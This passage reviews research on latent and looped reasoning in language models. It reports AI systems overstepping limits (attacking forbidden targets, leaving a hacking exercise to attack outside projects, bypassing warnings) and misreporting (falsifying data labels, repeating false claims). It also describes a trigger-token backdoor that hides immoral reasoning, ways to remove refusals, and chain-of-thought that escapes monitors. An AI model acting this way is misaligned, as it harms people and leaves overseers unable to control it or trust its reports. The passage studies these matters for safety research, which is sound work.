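The gains were mostly small. On grade-school problems, CODI's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 42.8% with GPT-2 and from 55.2% to 55.3% with Llama. The method helped more when the model had several attempts. The largest improvement was on a set of simple arithmetic problems, where the share solved within eight attempts rose from 45.0% to 57.1%.

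*Latent Thought Credit* (2026) refines how thoughts are rewarded. It samples several answers from the same thought and uses their average reward as the thought's value, which distinguishes a good thought from one that led to a good answer by luck. Two thoughts whose answers earn the same average reward still get the same value, whatever they contain.

These results make the drift argument more relevant than it was when Coconut appeared, because training latent reasoning on outcomes now works on small models. But the experiments by Özeren and Assenmacher, by You and colleagues and in *Latent-GRPO* rewarded correct mathematics, and none trained latent steps on human preferences or a safety policy. The same methods could use such a reward, since they require only a number for each answer. Whether values trained this way would carry over to new situations would depend on how much of each latent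 thought the training examples had used.

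## What experiments on small latent-reasoning models have found

Researchers usually test continuous thoughts on arithmetic or logic puzzles, which reveal little about a model's values. Ramjee used moral choices, and trained a small model to reason toward an immoral act in its latent steps while giving an acceptable answer. In other experiments, researchers have counted a looped model's harmful answers at different numbers of loops, or checked whether latent steps affect the answer at all. None of these experiments found a model's values drifting on their own, but they test some assumptions of the drift argument.

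### A model trained to hide immoral reasoning

Ramjee built MoralChain, a benchmark of 12,000 short stories about social situations. Each story gives a person's intention, a relevant norm, and a moral and an immoral way to act. For each story, GPT-4o wrote a moral and an immoral chain of reasoning, each five steps long. The moral chain discusses the norm and ends with the moral act, while the immoral chain discusses deception and harmful options but can end with either act.

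Ramjee trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in stages, much as Hao and colleagues trained Coconut. Ramjee added two new tokens, called T and O here, to the start of some prompts. Ramjee designed T to trigger immoral reasoning and O to let that reasoning show in the model's acts. After training, the model responded to 1,000 new stories under each of four conditions, and GPT-4o classified its acts as moral or immoral.

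| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Act in training | Moral acts in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

With both tokens, 87.6% of the acts were immoral. With T alone, the model acted morally almost as often as with neither token. The 2.5-point gap is small given that the classifier disagreed with the known labels about 8% of the time. Someone who saw only the acts would have had almost no sign that the model had learned immoral reasoning for those prompts.

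The experiment shows that acceptable answers can coexist with different latent states in a small model. But Ramjee trained the immoral reasoning into the model on purpose, and the model first learned to write it out in words. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training would produce this combination, and Ramjee acknowledges that misalignment that arises naturally may look different.

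It is less clear that the continuous thoughts carry the immorality. Ramjee calls a run armed if adding O to its prompt would make the act immoral. But adding O changes the prompt, so the model recomputes its thoughts. It could also learn to act immorally whenever the prompt contains both T and O, without using its thoughts. To help settle this, researchers could take the thoughts from a run with T, insert them into a run whose prompt contains O but not T, and see whether the act becomes immoral.

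The tests also used six thoughts, because that number gave the clearest differences in behavior. In training, six thoughts replaced only three of the five written steps, and the stage that replaced all five used ten.

### What the probe detected

Ramjee then tried to detect the hidden reasoning from the thoughts alone, using a probe. For each position l in the sequence of thoughts, the probe computes

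p(armed | z_l) = σ(w_l · z_l + b_l)

where z_l is the thought, and w_l and b_l are learned numbers. Ramjee trained the probes to distinguish prompts with T and O from prompts with O alone, where the acts differ. The real test was to distinguish prompts with T from prompts with neither token, where the acts are nearly always moral.

| Thought | Accuracy, T and O against O | Accuracy, T against neither |
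|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 93.4% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 58.3% |

By the sixth thought, the probe could tell the T prompts from ordinary ones only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Ramjee proposes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it as it settles on a moral act. Plots of the thoughts fit this account. When a prompt contains T alone, the thoughts start near those from prompts with both tokens and end near those from ordinary prompts.

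Ramjee chose the training comparison to stop the probe from simply recognizing a trigger token. O is present on both sides, so it cannot serve as a clue, but T is present on only one side, both in training and in the test. A probe that had learned only to detect T in the prompt would pass, and a trace of T that faded over six steps would produce the same decline in accuracy.

In favor of Ramjee's reading, thoughts from prompts with O alone largely overlapped with those from prompts with neither token, so an extra token does not have to change the thoughts visibly. However, this overlap appears in plots that reduce each thought to three dimensions, and a probe could find a difference that the plots don't show. Training a new probe to distinguish those two conditions would be an easy way to check this on the existing model. The reasoning is moral in both, so if that probe also reached about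 89%, the thoughts would evidently contain information about harmless tokens.

A decisive control would require training a new model with several tokens that trigger immoral reasoning and several neutral tokens that go with moral reasoning, all equally common. Researchers would then train the probe on some of the tokens and test it on the others. If it still separated the immoral runs from the neutral ones, it would have found a feature that immoral reasoning shares across tokens. If it failed on the new tokens, the original probe was probably detecting T.

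### Whether more loops make a model safer

Looped models let researchers vary the amount of latent computation without changing the weights. Zhu and colleagues trained their Ouro models with four loops, then tested them on 330 harmful requests at one to eight loops. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmful rate is the share of answers that got a 5. The models became safer with more loops, even beyond four. At four loops, the Thinking versions, which had extra reasoning training, had harmful rates of 0.9% (about three requests) for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 0.3% (about one request) for the 2.6-billion one.

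If latent computation tended to move a model away from its values, extra loops should have made the answers worse. Two studies from October 2026 repeated the test with other prompts and judges, and their results only partly agree with those of Zhu and colleagues. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, measured how often Ouro gave real help with 260 harmful requests, excluding garbled answers. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the base models on plain harmful requests and on adversarial versions designed to get around refusals. The table shows the share of the 1.4-billion-parameter models' answers that were harmful.

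| Loops | Thinking model, plain requests (Azizi and colleagues) | Base model, plain requests (Wang and colleagues) | Base model, adversarial requests (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 39.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 26.9% | 61.8% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 24.4% | 61.1% |

The Thinking model improved sharply with more loops. The base model showed no steady trend on plain requests and became roughly twice as harmful on adversarial ones. The larger base model also got worse on adversarial requests, from 48.1% at one loop to 71.5% at four. This may be because extra loops help a model follow complicated instructions, including malicious ones, but Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

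Adversarial prompts do not always have this effect, either. When Azizi and colleagues tried a few fixed adversarial templates on the larger Thinking model, the strongest template drew harmful help 83.0% of the time at one loop and 71.7% at four. Wang and colleagues used a different model and different attacks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. On this evidence, how more latent computation affects harmfulness depends on how developers trained the model and what users ask it.

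The two groups that found an improvement explain it differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model gives unsafe answers when it has trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and that more loops make this easier. Azizi and colleagues found that the smaller Thinking model could already tell them apart after one loop but still failed to refuse the harmful ones. A probe on its hidden states scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

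They traced refusal to a direction in the hidden states, which they found by subtracting the average state on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. Removing that direction from the smaller base model at four loops cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. The direction after one loop was quite different from the one after four, with a cosine similarity of 0.41, where 1 means the directions are the same.

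This matters for value drift because it shows that a model can recognize harm without acting on it. Carlsmith allowed for a model that understands honesty without caring about it, and Ouro running a single loop is a simple example of the same gap. A monitor that checked only whether the model represented harm correctly would have missed its failure to act on that representation.

The cause seems to be that training scored only the final loop. Azizi and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training therefore requires the refusal direction to exist only there. They gave the smaller base model two kinds of further refusal training and tested each version at one loop. The version scored only on the last loop refused 98.3% of harmful requests but also 86.5% of harmless ones. The version scored on a randomly chosen loop for each example refused 98.4% of harmful requests and 58.5% of harmless ones,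 which is still far too many, and its accuracy on mathematics at full depth did not change. Wang and colleagues also reduced harmful answers at every depth by training several depths together, although averaging the usual loss over all four loops was not enough. Values can therefore fail to carry over from one amount of latent computation to another, and training at varied depths can partly fix this.

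### What random damage does to refusals

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* instead tests the effect of changing the latent state while keeping the weights fixed. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) added random noise to a looped model's starting state at the last position of the prompt. With noise twice the size of the state, the smaller base Ouro model still wrote fluent text but refused only 25% of unsafe requests, compared with 73% without noise.

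Most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help. Of 73 responses that changed, 12 followed the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it, and 25 contained some reasoning but no final answer. In the Thinking models, the same noise made refusals more common. Noise fifty times the size of Huginn's state barely affected that model, which receives the prompt again on every loop, but it had refused only about 7% of requests without noise.

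So damage to a latent state can disturb a trained value before it disturbs the model's language, but it usually leaves the model confused. Representational drift during training would be different because training would keep whatever changes left the model competent, so the drift would not show up as misread prompts.

### Whether the thoughts affect the answer

An immoral latent step can do harm only if a later part of the computation uses it. Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's loops affect its decisions because the decisions keep changing from loop to loop. They asked the model whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs had the same meaning, and read its answer after each loop. Only 36.1% of the answers after two loops matched those after four.

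This is weaker evidence than it appears. There are only two possible answers, so two sets of random answers would agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% means that most answers reversed, which could happen if the model leaned toward "yes" at two loops and "no" at four, regardless of the question. Zhu and colleagues also observed the latent states without altering them. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in ordinary text generation, the Ouro models and two other looped models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, settled on 76% to 89% of their tokens in the first loop, but the rest could include the tokens that matter most.

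Altering the reasoning steps is a more direct test. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason either in writing or, using Coconut's method, in five continuous thoughts. For each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, they then replaced the model's reasoning with its reasoning for another question. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% with written reasoning but barely changed with continuous thoughts (60.9% to 61.0%), even though 17.9% of the answers were different.

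They also shifted the hidden states of harmful requests to make the requests look harmless to a probe, and counted how often the model then complied. Llama 3 8B complied 50% of the time when the shift was applied to its written reasoning, and 5% of the time when it was applied to its continuous thoughts. The figures for Llama 2 7B were 57.9% and zero. The difference was small for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 11.9% and 9.6%.

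Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous thoughts are placeholders and do not contain real reasoning. This conclusion is less general because their models learned continuous thoughts on artificial logic puzzles, and so may never have learned to use those thoughts to store anything useful for general knowledge or harmful requests. Five written steps also take up many more positions than five continuous thoughts, so changing the written steps can affect the model in more places.

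If continuous thoughts are placeholders, drift in them would do little harm, because the model's decisions would depend on computation elsewhere. Reading them would also not help an overseer, because a probe could detect only harmless thoughts in a model that was about to do something dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on shortcuts. In one experiment they trained a latent reasoner on questions preceded by a long passage that discussed the correct answer without identifying it as the answer. On test questions, the model's accuracy was close to 100% when the passage was about the right answer, 13% with no passage, and almost zero when the passage was about a wrong answer. A model that learned to recognize harm in this way might refuse requests that contain alarming words and help with dangerous ones that don't. But the reported results include no model that wrote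 out its reasoning, so they cannot show that continuous thoughts caused this reliance on the passage. The reliance rose sharply after the first round of training, when the thoughts were introduced, but by then the model had also seen more of the misleading examples.

### Right answers that ignore the reasons

Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, followed the use of reasoning throughout training. They worked with ProsQA, whose puzzles state a network of facts and ask which of two conclusions follows. In 405 puzzles they changed a link so that the correct answer switched from A to B, and confirmed the switch with a search algorithm. Their measure is

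responsiveness = P(the model answers B after the edit | it answered A before)

As a GPT-2 model trained by Coconut's method went from its 11th to its 20th pass through the training data, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Its responsiveness, the share of solved puzzles in which it also followed the edit, fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Out of every 100 puzzles, the number in which it did both fell from about 51 to 26. At the best checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on separate puzzles, responsiveness was 72.5% for written reasoning, 16.6% for Coconut and 3.8% for CODI.

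On 345 of the puzzles, a late version of the model was right 96.8% of the time after an edit that left the answer unchanged and 20.9% of the time after one that changed it, so the edits had not simply confused the model. It seems to have learned some pattern that usually gave the right answer but did not depend on the chain of facts.

A comparable failure in a moral decision would be serious. A model like the one in this experiment might correctly agree to share a patient's records when the patient has consented, but still agree after someone deletes the consent from the prompt. Tests on familiar cases would show its judgment improving even as it stopped using the facts that justified that judgment. The model would be failing to apply a value rather than adopting a new aim.

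The decline does not occur in every latent-reasoning model. Jin and colleagues also trained models on two versions of the same grade-school mathematics problems and replaced all the latent thoughts with random noise. As training went on, the noise changed fewer answers in the model that chose between two options, but more in the model that had to produce the number itself. Having only two options may make shortcuts easier to find, but the two models also differed in other ways. Latent thoughts probably matter more in open-ended tasks, which are closer to what companies want agents to do.

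In ProsQA, responsiveness fell when a continuous thought replaced a written step. When Jin and colleagues postponed one replacement by six passes, the fall came six passes later, which suggests that the replacement caused it. They then trained each new thought to predict the first token of the concept reached in the written step it replaced. This raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30% and improved accuracy. Responsiveness was still less than half that of written reasoning, but the gain suggests that giving the thoughts their own targets preserves some of the responsiveness lost when training on answers alone.

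### What the small scale leaves open

Small models may have little moral judgment to begin with. Zhu and colleagues broke down Ouro's results on a broad multiple-choice exam by subject. Going from one loop to four raised accuracy on elementary mathematics from 31.0% to 79.1%. On questions about moral scenarios, accuracy rose only from 24.4% to 26.3%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. Accuracy on moral disputes was higher, reaching 69.9%, but the near-chance results on moral scenarios make Ouro a poor subject for testing whether latent reasoning distorts moral judgment.

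The few comparisons between model sizes have mixed results. Azizi and colleagues found that, at one loop, the smaller Thinking model gave harmful help in 62.2% of its answers and the larger one in 34.4%. Wang and colleagues found that the larger base model was more harmful at every depth under adversarial prompts. Jin and colleagues found that responsiveness fell in a Llama model with about a billion parameters much as it did in GPT-2.

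The latent computation was also short. Ramjee used six thoughts, Zhang and colleagues used five, and Ouro runs four loops per token in normal use. Distortions that build up over hundreds of steps would not appear in any of these tests.

The studies of continuous thoughts also did not apply the training pressure that, according to the drift argument, causes drift. Ramjee, Zhang and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues all trained their models on example solutions. A model trained for months with rewards for finished tasks might come to depend much more heavily on its latent steps, and nobody has yet measured how that would affect its values.

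## What OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows about a deployed model with looped layers

The latent reasoners in these experiments were small, and the ones that used continuous thoughts had learned from example solutions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a commercial model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning and reportedly runs some of its layers more than once. In OpenAI's tests, it behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing. OpenAI attributes the better behavior to its training, but whether the looped layers helped make the written reasoning less revealing is in dispute.

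### The report and the reply

Two days before the release, The Information cited an anonymous source who said OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the panic that followed among safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded only with an expletive.

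Others objected more to the decision than to the model. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move potentially reckless. He pointed out that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

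Several of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so competitors have a strong reason to copy the design and extend it. Kokotajlo urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning, with technical specifications.

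Pachocki had already replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He added that monitoring could well become harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". He did not deny that Astra uses loops. He and several colleagues said that OpenAI had limited the loops so that the reasoning would stay legible.

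Astra still writes a chain of thought, and OpenAI has published samples of it. Some of the reporting was confused about this. Kahn, for example, describes the final answer as the only text that a looped model produces. Because Astra writes a chain of thought, it is only a partial case of latent reasoning, and we can learn little from it about a model that runs for hundreds of steps without writing anything.

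### What a factor of two allows

Doubling Sheffield and colleagues' 60-layer example gives an opaque depth of 10,320 by their measure, which is still within the range they found for open-weight reasoning models. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is close to an ordinary model and very far from the neuralese of *AI 2027*.

A factor of two still allows substantial looping. For example, a network with 60 layers could run the middle 20 four times, for a total of 40 + 4 × 20 = 120 layers of computation.

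The choice of GPT-4 for the comparison also matters, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the drop in monitorability is relative to Sol, the model Astra replaced. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing each model's depth, as Sheffield and colleagues want companies to do.

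*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* also discusses Greenblatt's worry that OpenAI might have trained Astra to work with many loops and then restricted it to a few in use. If so, the company could increase the number of loops as soon as it faced competitive pressure to do so. This could affect safety as well as legibility, because in the experiments on Ouro, a model that refused harmful requests at four loops often failed to refuse them at one. The results of safety tests on Astra at its present setting might therefore not hold at another. The essay also guesses, however, that looping may make a network slightly easier to monitor, because reusing the same weights limits what it can compute.

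Existing disclosure rules do not cover this question. As TNW points out, companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, with five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples do not show what the network computed between input and output.

### How Astra behaved in tests

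Most of the evidence on Astra's alignment comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation released with the model. One test grew out of the Hugging Face incident, in which the models had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark where a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string. For the test, OpenAI chose problems that are nearly or completely impossible and put a second copy of the string in the surrounding test infrastructure, where it was easier to reach but clearly out of bounds. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

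| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the out-of-bounds target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Retries or bypasses an action that a safety reviewer has blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes a misaligned outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

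OpenAI built the tests with warnings and blocked actions after Astra had finished training. It also did not train Astra on traps like the one in the hacking test, although training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. These results are therefore some evidence that the values carried over to unfamiliar situations. The office results also suggest this, because Astra acted much as OpenAI's written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation requires, even without the policy in its prompt. Adding the policy, as OpenAI does by default in the product, lowered Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0% but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

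These results are hard to interpret because Astra's reasoning often mentions that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which had access to a near-final version for three days, found such mentions in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the share was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a possible test made little difference, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

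The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked open-source software projects. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 runs in 500. Astra usually considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning and often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute has not established whether that suspicion explains the attacks. In separate tests, the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research of its own accord.

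### How much its reasoning revealed

To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a second model, the monitor, part of the record of a task and asks it a question about what Astra did. In some tests the researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether it influenced the answer. In others the monitor has to work out which steps the model took, or whether it cheated. The score is

g-mean² = (share of true cases that the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases that it clears)

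A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72, and one that flags every run scores zero.

Averaged over all the tests, monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that could read everything both scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw only the actions and final answers scored higher on Astra, but these are weaker than the other two kinds.

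Most of the loss comes from Astra writing less. At medium effort its chains of thought are much shorter than Sol's, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests. It remained in two, one on destructive actions and one on health questions where the researchers had added a patient's opinion. There the added material shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that material. In the health test, Astra acknowledged the added material in its final answers more often than Sol did, so some of the information missing from its chain of thought appeared there instead.

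Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt remarked that it seemed able to solve hard competition math problems this way. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. On Redwood Research's earlier trend, that increase would have taken about 3.4 years.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models ordinary exam questions with an arbitrary instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one example, the question asked for the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", and the instruction was to think about anything except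 the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A question like this needs only recall. Astra still has to write down its reasoning for hard enough tasks, and OpenAI has found no sign that it can hide a long piece of necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

Astra's good results are not fully independent of its bad ones, because OpenAI's monitor judged the simulated coding tasks partly by reading the model's chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. The fall from 73 flags to 34 would disappear if the monitor were only 47% as likely to notice serious misbehavior by Astra as by Sol, but that seems unlikely. The flagged cases that OpenAI describes involve visible actions, such as taking a secret token from a running service and using it to read messages, and Astra's actions were if anything easier for monitors to judge. The attacks on the forbidden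 target were also actions. However, one of the more impressive comparisons, from the hacking test, does depend on written thoughts. In that test, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about contacting other AI agents, against under 4% of Astra's. A model that writes down fewer of its thoughts will score better on this measure regardless of what it computes internally.

### Poor work with no visible reason

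Missing reasoning matters most when bad work and bad intent look the same from the outside. OpenAI gives the example of a model that does poorly at safety research. The model may have lacked the ability, made an honest mistake, or held back on purpose. A chain of thought can help distinguish these explanations, but only if it contains some reasoning. An empty one wouldn't rule out that the model held back, because deciding not to try takes little reasoning and Astra can do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down.

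Researchers can still learn something by changing the prompt and counting how often the model misbehaves. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In a further 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. The original rate would have produced about 34 runs with falsified labels, so random error is a poor explanation. Something in Astra's processing was sensitive to the consequences of lying. Researchers cannot tell from these counts what motive Astra had, if any. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

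### Whether the loops are responsible

In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. This control increased during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI was also fairly confident that training had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports a broader claim by Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, that monitorability had fallen because the models had become more intelligent.

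Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on how to build language models, reached a similar view from outside OpenAI. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of his article, stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written reasoning. Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens to get similar results, and nobody concludes from this that Sol is harder to interpret. This is a good argument about length, but it does less to explain the two tests in which Astra's reasoning stayed less informative at equal length.

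These replies also conflate how well a model controls what it writes with how much it can do without writing, and the two may have different causes. OpenAI's confident statement in the system card was about control over writing. How much the model can do without writing probably matters more here, because shorter and emptier chains of thought account for most of the loss.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), co-written by Pachocki, separately examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. Reinforcement learning and model-written text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve its ability to reason without one. The researchers regard both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability,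 but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

This partly supports what Pachocki had written in September. Monitoring would become harder even if nobody changed the architecture, because pretraining keeps improving. But architecture can add to the problem, so his assurance that the difficulty does not depend on it was too simple as a general account.

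The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}))

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means more accurate prediction. Predicting text more accurately could plausibly help a model to reason silently. People often write down a conclusion without the working that led to it, and to predict the conclusion, a model has to do some of that working in its hidden states. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning. draganover adds that architectural improvements, such as Astra's reported loops, can increase silent reasoning further, and asks all the leading companies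 to publish how perplexity and silent reasoning are related in their own models.

On this account, "a smarter model" and "a looped model" are compatible explanations. Loops could reduce monitorability directly, by allowing more computation before each token. They could also reduce it indirectly, because a design that uses computing power more efficiently can reach lower perplexity, and lower perplexity brings more silent reasoning. Only the direct effect is specific to recurrence, since any other efficiency gain would also have the indirect one, including gains that nobody would describe as neuralese. Attributing Astra's losses in monitorability to its loops would require comparing it with a version that has the same data and perplexity but no repeated layers.

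OpenAI attributes the improvement in behavior to work at every stage of training, from the mixture of text in pretraining to the grading in reinforcement learning. It also taught Astra its written specification through a large and varied set of worked examples. The improvement therefore isn't particular evidence that the loops helped, either. Astra does show that alignment training can still work in a large model that reuses some layers. This is evidence against the broadest version of the drift argument, that feedback stops reaching the reasoning once part of it is latent. It is weak evidence against the more careful versions, because they concern models with far more latent computation than Astra seems to have.

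### Values and generalization in "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki returned to the subject in *An Alien Mind*, three days after the release. He does not include recurrence among his reasons for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, and most of the essay is about value alignment. By this he means whether a model holds to general principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when the situation is unfamiliar or hostile. He considers this more important in the long run than goal alignment, which is whether a model tries to accomplish the goal it has been set. He thinks the hard part of value alignment is generalization, because smarter models work with higher-level concepts, in settings that resemble their training less and less, and nobody can be sure how they will extend the values they were taught.

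His example is the Hugging Face incident. The models kept to one boundary by not trying to manipulate people, but they took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The UK institute's exercises with Astra look like a milder case of the same behavior. Astra almost always respected limits that the instructions spelled out, but it was much less reliable when it had to infer them.

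Pachocki sees weaknesses in both main ways of training values. Rewarding good behavior during reinforcement learning works well on average, but it depends on which situations the training covered. Building on what a model learned in pretraining gives broader habits, but heavy training can distort them. Neither weakness has much to do with whether the model reasons in words, so looped and ordinary models would face both. If Pachocki is right, the form of the reasoning matters mainly for whether anyone can see the failure.

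Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that without a satisfactory theory of generalization, the ability to check alignment by experiment may be even more important than the methods for producing it. OpenAI has relied mainly on the chain of thought for this checking. Much of a model's ability comes from reasoning it writes down, which an overseer can read. But this kind of monitoring was never meant to expose tendencies that a model can act on without writing. As models do more without writing, monitoring misses more, whether or not the models have looped layers. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds it alarming that the company's main safety bet is on a tool its own chief scientist describes as "progressively diminishing". Pachocki hopes to strengthen chain-of-thought monitoring and combine it with monitors that read a network's internal states, but he does not believe that any company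 has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

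## Whether refusals and safety filters still work

Besides monitoring a model's reasoning, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many run a safety filter, a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. Neither refusals nor filters obviously need the reasoning to be in words, since a model can refuse without first writing any reasoning and a filter can screen an answer without access to the reasoning behind it. But developers have recently made refusals more reliable by training models to reason about safety in writing, and it is unclear how much of that gain would remain if models switched to latent reasoning.

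### How a model refuses

In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that safety training in ordinary chat models acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer. These models usually refuse after opening with an apology and keep complying once they have started to, so anyone who can influence the opening can often get around the training. The same year, Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a "refusal direction" in the hidden states of such models and found that adding it makes a refusal more likely.

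A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to estimate, from the hidden state at each of these tokens, how likely the model was to refuse. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples. In models with weak safety training, including small ones that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, the score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, then held steady at about the level of better-aligned models. The score fell sharply over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning, and the model complied.

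Yin and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions. Switching off about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful requests that succeeded below 10%. Because this can damage other abilities, they also proposed a repair through training. They gave each training example the score

I − I′

where I is the refusal score during the reasoning and I′ is the score at the end. They then trained only on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of a set of 40,000. The table shows how often two of the DeepSeek models gave harmful help.

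| Safety training | Direct requests, 8B model | Direct requests, 7B model | Disguised requests, 8B model | Disguised requests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The smaller set also did less damage to general knowledge, costing about one point on a broad exam instead of two or more.

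The probe may be detecting harmful topics more than an intention to refuse, because all its training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and all its other examples came from ordinary chat. If so, the models represented the request as harmful throughout, but this did not affect the answer.

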